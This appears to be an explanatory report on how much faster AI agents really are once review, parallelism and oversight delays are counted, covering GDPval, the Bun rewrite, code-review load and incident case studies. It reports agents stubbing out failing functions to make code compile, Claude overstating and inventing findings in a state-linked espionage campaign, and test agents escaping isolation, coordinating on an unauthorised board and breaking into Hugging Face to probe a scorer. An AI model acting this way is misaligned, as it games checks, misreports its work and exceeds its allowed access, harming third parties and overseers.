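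The two companies' positions are closer than their slogans. Yutori accepts that some applications and websites can't be fully operated through code, and when an agent gets a correct result by unintended means, it treats that as a flaw to remove from its training tasks. Steelman Labs accepts that some people see the shortcuts as an advantage. The method hardly matters to someone who wants 100 files renamed, but it matters a great deal for a claim that an agent can take over any work a person does on a screen, because a speed measured on scripts doesn't carry over to software that can't be scripted.

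The same problem affects comparisons between agents. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) tested its agent on *OSWorld 2.0* with both screen and command-line tools, while the benchmark's official results mostly come from agents limited to screen actions. Even those agents can open a terminal window on the desktop, and terminal commands made up 24.7% of the actions that *OSWorld 2.0* analysed. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, lets agents use both kinds of tools from the start. Only 34% of its public tasks name graphical software as the main tool, so a fast result there may involve little clicking.

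### Where the shortcut works

| Kind of work | Can code replace the screen? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Files and system settings | Yes | Renaming photos, changing ten settings at once |
| Tables, text and web pages | Usually | Cleaning a spreadsheet in Python, writing a page in HTML |
| Websites | Often, if the agent can reach the page's code or the site's internal addresses | Buying a train ticket |
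| Office documents, video projects and 3D models | Partly | Editing a workbook's underlying file |
| Scanned or photographed documents | Unreliably | Reading amounts from bills |
| Moving screens and games of reaction | Only by going around them | Closing a moving pop-up |

Using code instead of the interface is riskiest with office documents and video projects, because the result can look right even when the file has lost structure that the application's menus normally protect. In the purchasing task of *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows below it. In a video-editing task, it produced a similar-looking video without the editable timeline that the user needed. Opus 4.7 did the purchasing task through the interface and kept the workbook intact, but still missed one of the approvals.

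People also struggle to automate the reading of photographed documents. One freelancer in Wang and colleagues' study looked for text-recognition software to read the bills, got poor results and abandoned the task, although it would have been easier to look at each picture and type in the number.

A person and an agent can also divide a task along this line. Manus failed a data-analysis task because it couldn't navigate the company's file storage. When a person found the files and provided them, Manus produced a correct spreadsheet, and the analysis took 68.7% less time than the person needed alone, a speed ratio of about 3.2.

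## The claim of a hundredfold speed-up, before and after checking

Wang and colleagues' agents were about 8.5 times as fast as freelancers, not counting the time someone would need to check the agents' work. A far more famous figure also leaves out checking time. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that leading AI models could do professional tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Why CxOs, enterprises need to follow OpenAI’s GDPval LLM benchmark*. The claim spread through reports such as Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) and Colvin's *OpenAI study suggests AI may be about to eclipse human expertise* (2025), which appeared in Fortune's newsletter for chief executives.

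Both outlets reported OpenAI's caveat that the figure leaves out the human work needed to use the model, but neither mentioned that the study behind the claim also estimates how much of the speed-up remains after experts check the results and redo those they reject. For GPT-5, this checking and redoing reduces the speed-up from 90-fold to 1.12-fold.

### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The OpenAI researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they picked the occupations that consist mainly of computer work and have the highest total earnings. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own work into tasks. Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's finished product. One task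 that Colvin mentions concerns the final testing of a cable-spooling truck for underground mines.

The blind grading covers only 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. An expert in the same occupation received the request and the files, and ranked two or more unlabelled products. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The blinding wasn't perfect, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

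The models received the files directly instead of working through a screen, and OpenAI's models could search the web and run code. The tasks also exclude work that needs proprietary software or communication with other people. The hundredfold figure therefore belongs with the figures for script-writing agents in the previous section.

To calculate the speed-up, Patwardhan and colleagues divided the experts' working time by the models' running time. The experts reported how long each task had taken them, and other experts checked these reports. The working times averaged 404 minutes. The running times came from the response times that OpenAI's servers recorded. GPT-5's ratio of 90 implies that it needed about four and a half minutes per task.

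Colvin names Claude as the clear winner on quality and then credits "the best models" with the hundredfold speed. The study's speed analysis covers only four OpenAI models, so it has no such figure for Claude.

### Adding the time to check and redo the work

Suppose a professional gives a task to a model, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. Let H be the time the professional needs for the task, M the model's running time, R the review time, and w the acceptance rate, meaning the share of results that pass the review. The professional always spends M and R, and spends H as well in the share 1 − w of cases where the result fails. The average time to an accepted result is therefore

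T = M + R + (1 − w)H

A task that takes an hour by hand takes 0.6 minutes with a model that runs a hundred times faster. If reviewing the result takes 15 minutes, and half the results fail and have to be redone by hand, the average time is 0.6 + 15 + 30 = 45.6 minutes, an overall speed-up of 1.3 times. The next table changes one or two of these assumptions at a time.

| Case | Model time | Review time | Acceptance rate | Average time | Speed ratio |
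|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 min | 15 min | 50% | 45.6 min | 1.3 |
| Model that takes no time at all | 0 min | 15 min | 50% | 45 min | 1.3 |
| Slow model | 30 min | 15 min | 50% | 75 min | 0.8 |
| Quicker review | 0.6 min | 1.5 min | 50% | 32.1 min | 1.9 |
| More reliable model | 0.6 min | 15 min | 90% | 21.6 min | 2.8 |
| Quicker review and more reliable model | 0.6 min | 1.5 min | 90% | 8.1 min | 7.4 |

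Cutting the running time from 30 minutes to 0.6 turns a loss into a gain, but removing the last 0.6 minutes changes almost nothing. Raising the acceptance rate by one percentage point would also save 0.6 minutes, because it spares the professional 1% of an hour's work. Once a model is this fast, only better results or faster checking can make much difference.

Patwardhan and colleagues use the same formula. For R they took the average time that graders spent on a task when they first saw it, 109 minutes. They also calculated what happens if the professional runs the model again after a rejection, up to n times, before doing the work by hand. The professional reaches attempt k only if all the earlier attempts failed, which has probability (1 − w)ᵏ⁻¹. Adding up the expected time for each attempt gives

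Tₙ = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) / w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

With unlimited attempts, the second term disappears and the average time becomes (M + R) / w. At an acceptance rate of 25%, for example, the professional needs four attempts on average and reviews each one.

| Model | Acceptance rate | Running time only | One attempt, then by hand | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
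| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

Including the time spent checking reverses the models' ranking by speed. GPT-4o has the shortest running time, but an expert who relied on it would work more slowly than one who worked without it. GPT-5 has the longest running time but saves the most time once checking is included. Checking also shrinks GPT-5's cost advantage, from 474-fold to 1.18-fold with one attempt and 1.63-fold with unlimited attempts.

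Rearranging the formula shows that trying a model saves time only if w is greater than (M + R) / H, so the acceptance rate must exceed the share of the job's normal time that one attempt and its review take. That threshold is 28% for GPT-5 and 27% for GPT-4o, which had an acceptance rate of 12.5%. Retrying beats a single attempt under the same condition, so more attempts increase the time saved with GPT-5 and the time lost with GPT-4o.

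### How much could the estimate be off?

Several of the study's assumptions make GPT-5 look slower than it would be in practice. The graders had to read an unfamiliar task and compare at least two products, while a professional who set the task already knows what to look for. If the review took half as long, GPT-5's ratio with one attempt would rise from 1.12 to 1.32. Human work often needs a review too, and adding 109 minutes of review to everything the expert produces by hand gives a ratio of 1.20.

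The acceptance standard has a larger effect. The study counts every result that lost to the professional's as unusable. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing results, they most often judged them acceptable but worse than the professional's. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If a user accepted the rest, GPT-5's acceptance rate would rise to about 82% and its speed ratio to 2.2. Halving the review time as well would raise the ratio to 3.1, still far below 90.

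Other assumptions inflate the estimated time savings. The formula leaves out the time to write the request, and GDPval's requests are unusually complete. In a separate test, requests shortened to 42% of their original length led to worse results because GPT-5 struggled to work out the missing context. With one attempt, GPT-5 saves an average of 44 minutes per task, so a professional who spent 44 extra minutes explaining the task to the model would save no time.

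The calculation also combines averages from very different tasks. Acceptance rates were highest on tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, so the rejected tasks tend to be the ones that take longest to redo. The figure for unlimited attempts is especially sensitive to differences between tasks. If GPT-5 passed 60% of the time on half the tasks and 18% on the other half, the average would still be 39%, but the many retries on the harder half would lower the ratio from 1.39 to just under 1. Astra's repeated runs on OSWorld, where it mostly failed the same tasks each time, suggest that such differences are common. A sensible user would give up on the harder tasks after one or two attempts. As the study points out, a user can also improve the request after each failure and gets quicker at reviewing.

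The human time is uncertain as well. The speed analysis gives an average of 404 minutes (6.7 hours) for the 220 tasks, but the study's summary of task characteristics gives 9.5 hours for the same tasks. Using the longer time raises GPT-5's ratio only to 1.24, because both the work by hand and the redone work take longer.

### Newer models

The acceptance rates in the study are now out of date. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), expert judges rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than the professional's in 70.9% of comparisons, up from 38.8% for GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

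The raw speed-up OpenAI claimed became much smaller over the same period. In December 2025 OpenAI said GPT-5.2 worked at more than 11 times the speed of professionals. Based on the 2025 average of 404 minutes by hand, that implies GPT-5.2 ran for up to 37 minutes, about eight times as long as GPT-5. The company tested GPT-5.2 at the highest reasoning setting in ChatGPT, which may account for much of the difference.

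The following estimates use the newer acceptance rates in the formula and keep the 2025 working and review times. For GPT-5.5, the lower ratio is based on the same 37 minutes of running time, and the upper ratio is based on none.

| Model | Running time only | Wins or ties | One attempt, then by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90 | 39% | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | more than 11 | 70.9% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | assumed 11 or more | 84.9% | 2.0–2.4 |
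| Perfect model with no running time | unlimited | 100% | 3.7 |

GPT-5.2 takes much longer to run than GPT-5, but an expert using GPT-5.2 finishes sooner because more of its work passes. If the judges had accepted only clear wins, 49.8% of GPT-5.2's results would have passed and its ratio would have been 1.16. Even a perfect, instantaneous model would give a ratio of only 3.7 if someone still spent 109 minutes checking each result.

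Later releases don't include a comparable acceptance rate. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports results on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, as Elo ratings. These rank models by their results against each other and don't measure how often a professional would accept the work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored about 45 points lower. On the usual Elo scale, Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol. Fewer turns probably make Astra faster, but on a 404-minute task, each percentage point drop in acceptance adds about four minutes to the expert's work on average.

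The same model can also have very different success rates on different work. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval, 46.9% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests long professional workflows, and 12.9% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. Astra scored higher on the last two, with 59.3% and 41.4% in OpenAI's launch tables. Using GPT-5.5's three scores as acceptance rates in the one-hour example gives speed ratios of 2.4, 1.3 and 0.9. An acceptance rate from GDPval therefore can't replace a company's trial on its own tasks.

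### Automatic, sampled and skipped checks

The argument that speed stops mattering depends on a person reviewing every result. If software could check each result instantly and without error, the user could let the model retry until a result passed. In the one-hour example, the average time would be M / w = 1.2 minutes, a 50-fold speed-up. A model twice as fast would give a 100-fold speed-up.

Few kinds of work have such a check. *Measuring Agents in Production* (December 2025) names programming as a rare case, because developers can compile the code and run tests, though human review still limits software teams. An agent that prepares insurance requests may have no comparable test, so its developers learn of a mistake only after it has lost money or delayed a patient's approval.

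A second model can act as the judge, but it will pass some bad results. Suppose it is right 90% of the time, on good and bad results alike, and half of the first model's attempts are good. The average time is still 1.2 minutes, but one in ten of the results that pass is bad. GDPval's own automatic grader was much less reliable, agreeing with human experts in 66% of comparisons. The experts agreed with one another in 71%, and Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full replacement for them.

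Deployed systems often combine human review with a model that judges results. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production*, 74% of the developers who answered the question relied on people to check results, and 52% used a model as a judge. Every team the researchers interviewed about such a judge also used human reviewers. In two of the systems, the judge rates its confidence in each result, and experts review the low-confidence results and a random sample of the rest.

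For example, suppose the model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person an hour, and gets 90 right. The judge marks 20 results as doubtful, including eight of the ten bad ones, and people also review a tenth of the remaining 80. They check 28 results at 15 minutes each and redo about eight tasks. Including the model's running time, this averages 9.7 minutes per task, a speed ratio of 6.2, compared with 2.8 if people check everything. About two bad results go undetected, compared with about seven if people chose 28 results at random.

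Skipping the review restores the full hundredfold speed-up, but the bad results go into use. Whether that makes sense depends on L, the loss from using a bad result, measured in minutes of work. Reviewing costs R every time plus H for each bad result, assuming the reviewer finds the fault. Skipping costs L for each bad result. Skipping is therefore cheaper if

L < H + R / (1 − w)

For a one-hour task with a 15-minute review, skipping the review saves time on average if a bad result would waste less than 90 minutes at an acceptance rate of 50%, 3.5 hours at 90%, or 26 hours at 99%. More reliable models therefore make it reasonable to skip the review on more kinds of work. An internal draft might qualify even at 50%, since a bad one wastes little more than the time needed to rewrite it.

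But some losses are far worse than the average. Experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. That is nearly 2% of all its results, so a company that used a thousand of them unchecked could expect about 18 such mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their speed and cost ratios don't include the damage such errors cause.

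### When nobody is waiting

Many users don't need the result at once. If an agent works overnight, nobody spends working time waiting for it, and the task takes only R + (1 − w)H of the person's time. In the one-hour example that is 45 minutes, whether the agent runs for half a minute or eight hours. A slower agent that gets more results accepted is then the better choice, unless a rejection in the morning would leave too little time before a deadline.

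Most deployed agents seem to work under such conditions. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 66% of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had no set limit. Of the 20 systems studied through interviews, 15 could run in the background, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. They include agents that prepare insurance approvals for clinicians and agents that help software engineers sort incident reports. The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks and described systems from 2025, so the percentages are only a rough guide to agents in general.

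The interviewed developers said that agents taking minutes still outperformed people tenfold, and called this advantage critical when staff are short and have other main duties. The tenfold figure is self-reported, not measured in a timed experiment. When staff are short, the time counted for people may also include days when the task waits in a queue. An agent that answers in five minutes can then cut the wait from days to minutes, even if a person would need only ten minutes for the work itself.

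Five of the 20 systems had to respond in real time. For the voice agents among them, delay was the main obstacle to deployment. A caller won't wait four and a half minutes for a better answer, and no expert can review each reply before the agent speaks it.

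## Many agents at once: the Bun rewrite and the limits of review

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at once to translate a large program into another programming language. The job took 11 days, and he thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to do it by hand. The speed came mainly from the number of agents. Each one may well have worked more slowly than an engineer, but together they wrote far more code than Sumner could read.

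*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the rewrite of Bun, a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs. Bun has over 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and Sumner used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5, so he has an interest in the result.

The old code was 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. In Zig, programmers must specify when the program releases memory it no longer needs. Mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler, the software that turns source code into a runnable program, rejects many of these mistakes.

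### Dividing the work

Sumner ran about 50 workflows over the 11 days. Each was a loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that handed out tasks to many copies of the model. At the peak, four workflows ran at once, each with 16 agents and its own working copy of the code.

Before translation began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. A workflow then determined how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and saved the results for the other agents. Sumner tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

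One agent translated a file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents didn't see the first agent's reasoning and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

The agents interfered with each other's work. About two minutes into the full run, one agent set aside unfinished changes in the shared copy of the code, another restored them, and then an agent ran a command that discards unsaved work. The disk was too small to give every agent its own copy, so Sumner banned such commands and divided the agents among four copies. They still shared one machine, and one slow file search could freeze the disk for minutes.

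According to the project's log, the agents added about 800,000 lines on 4 May, the first day of translation, none of which worked yet. Sumner had wanted to split the program into about 100 parts, but many of them depended on each other in circles. After agents removed these circular dependencies, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which 64 agents fixed part by part. They then worked through the failing tests, and the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in the two days after the first run on Bun's test servers. On 14 May the tests passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged the new code into Bun's main version.

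### Checking a million lines

The merged change added 1,009,272 lines. Reading them at one line per second would take 280 hours, or 35 working days, more than three times as long as the rewrite took. Sumner read many of them alongside the Zig original. For the rest, he relied on automatic checks, and he looked at whether the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies.

Bun already had a large test suite written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check the Rust version. On one Linux system they make about 1.4 million checks. Sumner deleted and skipped none of the tests, and confirmed that they were running. He had reason to be careful, because when he told the agents to get the code to compile, they had replaced functions that contained errors with empty stand-ins.

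The reviewing agents caught some bugs that the compiler had accepted. In one case, the program passed a block of memory to a library that would close it later, but then freed it immediately. The library would have kept using the memory after it was freed.

The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one operation sat inside a check that Zig always runs but Rust removes from release versions. As a result, a feature that updates a web page while a developer edits it worked in testing builds but broke in release versions. Another fault came from a placeholder an agent left in the code. It lowered the limit on file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. However, Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes.

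### How much faster was it?

The estimate of three engineers for a year is Sumner's own judgement, and he doesn't break it down. He wrote the first version of Bun alone in a year, so he does know the code well. The team wouldn't have done the job by hand anyway, because that would have meant a year without new features or bug fixes.

The speed ratio also depends on when the job counts as finished:

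| End point in 2026 | Days since 3 May | Ratio to one year |
|---|---|---|
| Merge into Bun's main code, 14 May | 11 | 33 |
| First Claude Code release to use it, 17 June | 45 | 8 |
| General release of Bun 1.4, still pending on 19 July | more than 77 | under 5 |

The later ratios may be too low, because Sumner doesn't say whether his year includes testing after the merge. Willison (2026), a programmer outside the company, confirmed that Claude Code contained the Rust version and noted that Bun 1.4 was still available only as a preview.

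If all 64 agents had run around the clock for 11 days, they would have worked 16,896 hours, or 2,112 eight-hour days. Three engineers work about 690 days a year, assuming 230 days each. On these figures, an agent did about a third as much work per hour as an engineer. The true fraction was probably higher, since 64 was the peak number of agents. If the agents worked half those hours, it would be about two-thirds.

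The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or $55,000 for each engineer-year in Sumner's estimate, not counting his own time.

A rewrite also has to keep up with the original. In November Willison (2026) quoted Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, as saying that curl had gained over 200 bug fixes in little more than three weeks and that none of its Rust rewrites had them. Bun avoided this problem because its own team moved to the new version.

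### What limits throughput

If N agents work on separate tasks with success rate s, and a run takes an average time T, then

throughput = N × s / T

Suppose a person needs one hour for a task and always succeeds, while an agent needs five hours and succeeds 60% of the time. The agent's speed ratio is 0.2. But 50 such agents finish 50 × 0.6 / 5 = 6 tasks an hour, six times as many as the person.

On a single large project, extra agents help only where the work divides. Let W be the time a person needs for the project, k the factor by which each agent is slower, and q the share of the work that has to happen in sequence. If the rest divides evenly, then

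project time = k × W × (q + (1 − q) / N)

For a 100-hour project and 50 agents that are each five times slower than the person but always succeed, this gives:

| Work that has to happen in sequence | Project time | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 hours | 10 |
| 5% | 34.5 hours | 2.9 |
| 10% | 59 hours | 1.7 |
| 20% | 108 hours | 0.9 |

When 10% of the work can't be divided among agents, doubling the number of agents saves only 4.5 hours, while doubling each agent's speed saves 29.5. So each agent's speed matters a great deal for work that is hard to divide. The Bun rewrite was unusually easy to divide because each file had an original to copy, but even there the agents couldn't run the tests until the program compiled.

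The formula leaves out conflicts between agents, which can undo finished work, and computing costs, which rise with every copy. It also leaves out review time. The 50 agents in the example hand in ten attempts an hour. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each, they can check four an hour, of which 2.4 pass on average, so adding agents only lengthens the queue. The earlier calculation of checking time showed the same limit for a professional working with one model.

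### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineering productivity within a year, starting in June 2025. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

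| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Developers thus produced 2.09 times as many pull requests as before, though part of the increase reflects changes across the whole company. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, and attribute a 1.46-fold increase to adopting and using AI. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The increase doesn't seem to come from splitting work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

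The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. People reviewed more code than before, but not nearly enough to keep up. If the shares in the table and the total volume start from the same period, the number of pull requests with a human review rose about 2.4-fold, and the number without one rose about ninefold.

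Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, one in ten pull requests with a written human comment took longer than about 63 hours to get through review. This threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The overall delay fell again only because more changes bypassed careful human review.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They say developers merged an essentially flat share of pull requests, although they report in a footnote that it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. But a high merge rate is weak evidence of quality when review has become more lenient. Neither measure captures faults that nobody has noticed yet, or code that will be hard to maintain.

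He and colleagues call their results an "upper envelope" because the company offered unusually good conditions. It put no limit on spending on AI tools, encouraged experiments and had many new code repositories. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Spending also rose sharply. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code went from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and spending per pull request increased more than tenfold.

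Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI received a review from another person. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. These contributors' rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of the gap comes from their earlier habits.

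### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI measures its researchers' use of agents by adding up the agents' running time. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays", each equal to eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labour. That is 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates. Many of those hours overlapped, because researchers ran several agents at once and some agents started others.

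The 3.1 figure measures how long agents ran, not how much work they did compared with the researchers. A failed run adds as much to the total as a successful run of the same length. If OpenAI doubled its agents' speed and gave them the same work, the number of agent-workdays would halve. At its peak, the Bun rewrite used 192 agent-workdays a day under one engineer. Over the whole project, it used up to three agent-workdays for each day of human engineering in Sumner's estimate. If OpenAI's agents were equally productive, 3.1 agent-workdays would replace about one day of human work, but research may be harder to divide among agents than a translation with a complete test suite.

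Use grew quickly in the autumn. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. The 3.1 figure is per human workday, so the two aren't directly comparable. If researchers work five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about eight per workday.

The success rates are better evidence of finished work. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These hours are estimates of human time and don't show how long the agents took. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not account for the whole increase.

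The rates differ widely by kind of work. OpenAI gives three of the following figures, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site ixbt.com, adds the other two:

| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
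| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Work that agents can't complete alone may still save time if a person steps in. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Another AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and the data exclude tasks with unclear outcomes.

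People also have to find the mistakes in work that looks complete. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that such work can need substantial correction. Suppose a three-hour task takes half an hour to review, and the researcher redoes the task by hand if the agent fails. At a 46% success rate, delegating saves the researcher about 53 minutes per task. At 79% it saves nearly two hours, and at 25% only 15 minutes. A researcher with 16 agents on such tasks would have eight hours of reviewing after each round, before redoing any failed tasks.

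## Incidents in which machines acted before people could respond

A researcher can wait until the next day to review eight hours of agents' work. But when software acts directly on a stock market or another company's servers, each action takes effect at once, so people have to stop the software before it does serious harm.

Two delays matter here. The *detection delay* is the time from the first harmful action until the people who could stop the machine realise that something is wrong. The *stopping delay* is the time from then until the machine stops. If N machines each do harm at a steady rate r until somebody stops them, then

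harm = N × r × (detection delay + stopping delay)

Halving the machines' speed helps as much as halving their number or the total delay before people intervene. But if the machines would finish before then, slowing them down helps only if it leaves some of their work undone when people step in.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router sent millions of unintended orders to the market. The router was ordinary software, with no AI, that split customers' orders into smaller ones and passed them on.

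The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated and reported in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that a technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still contained a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was originally designed to stop sending orders once it had traded as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted those shares and didn't retest the function. When a new type of order activated it in 2012, it kept sending orders without limit.

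| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installs the new code in stages and misses one server |
| 1 August, 8:01 | Automatic e-mails about the error begin; staff receive 97 before the market opens |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and senior staff see large positions building up |
| Next 45 minutes | The router makes over 4 million trades while staff look for the fault |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders |

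The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. A trader who made one trade every two seconds would need 278 eight-hour days to make as many. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in others. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

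Senior staff saw the positions growing at the open, so the detection delay was close to zero and nearly all of the 45 minutes was stopping delay. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began sending unwanted orders too.

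Knight could also have prevented the loss. The 97 e-mails named the router and the error, and the first arrived 89 minutes before the market opened. But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

The SEC found that the router did not adequately check the orders it sent against those it received. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders. The monitoring system relied on people to spot trouble, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. If the final positions of $6.65 billion had built up evenly in that account, they would have passed $2 million within the first second, and only an automatic limit could have acted that quickly. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies.

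Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The rule requires brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its systems used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that system but didn't broadly review its defences against erroneous orders.

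### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The company estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

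Anthropic first announced a rate of thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The original figure was too high by a factor of several hundred or more. Several requests per second is more than a person can make by hand, but simple scanning programs have been much faster for decades. The more unusual claim is that the model also decided what most of the requests should be.

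Anthropic said Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, Claude claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results before using them, so the request rate doesn't show how much faster the whole campaign became.

Outside security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could use to check Anthropic's account of the attack or search their own systems. Critics also pointed out that the attackers used common tools, and doubted that the attackers could get so much more out of Claude than other users do. Anthropic remains the only source for the 80 to 90% figure, which depends on how one weighs thousands of routine operations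 against a few human decisions.

Anthropic said it detected the activity in mid-September 2025, then spent ten days investigating and banning accounts as it found them. It didn't say when the campaign began, so readers can't calculate how long detection took.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

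METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the attack itself. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Hugging Face thought the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

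The times in the following table are in UTC and come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026:

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the test and decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | After an internal service fails, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of it; they take it offline and rebuild it |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
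| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face for the first time |
| 11 July, 16:07 | They run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI points to unusual activity on its own systems |
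| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack |

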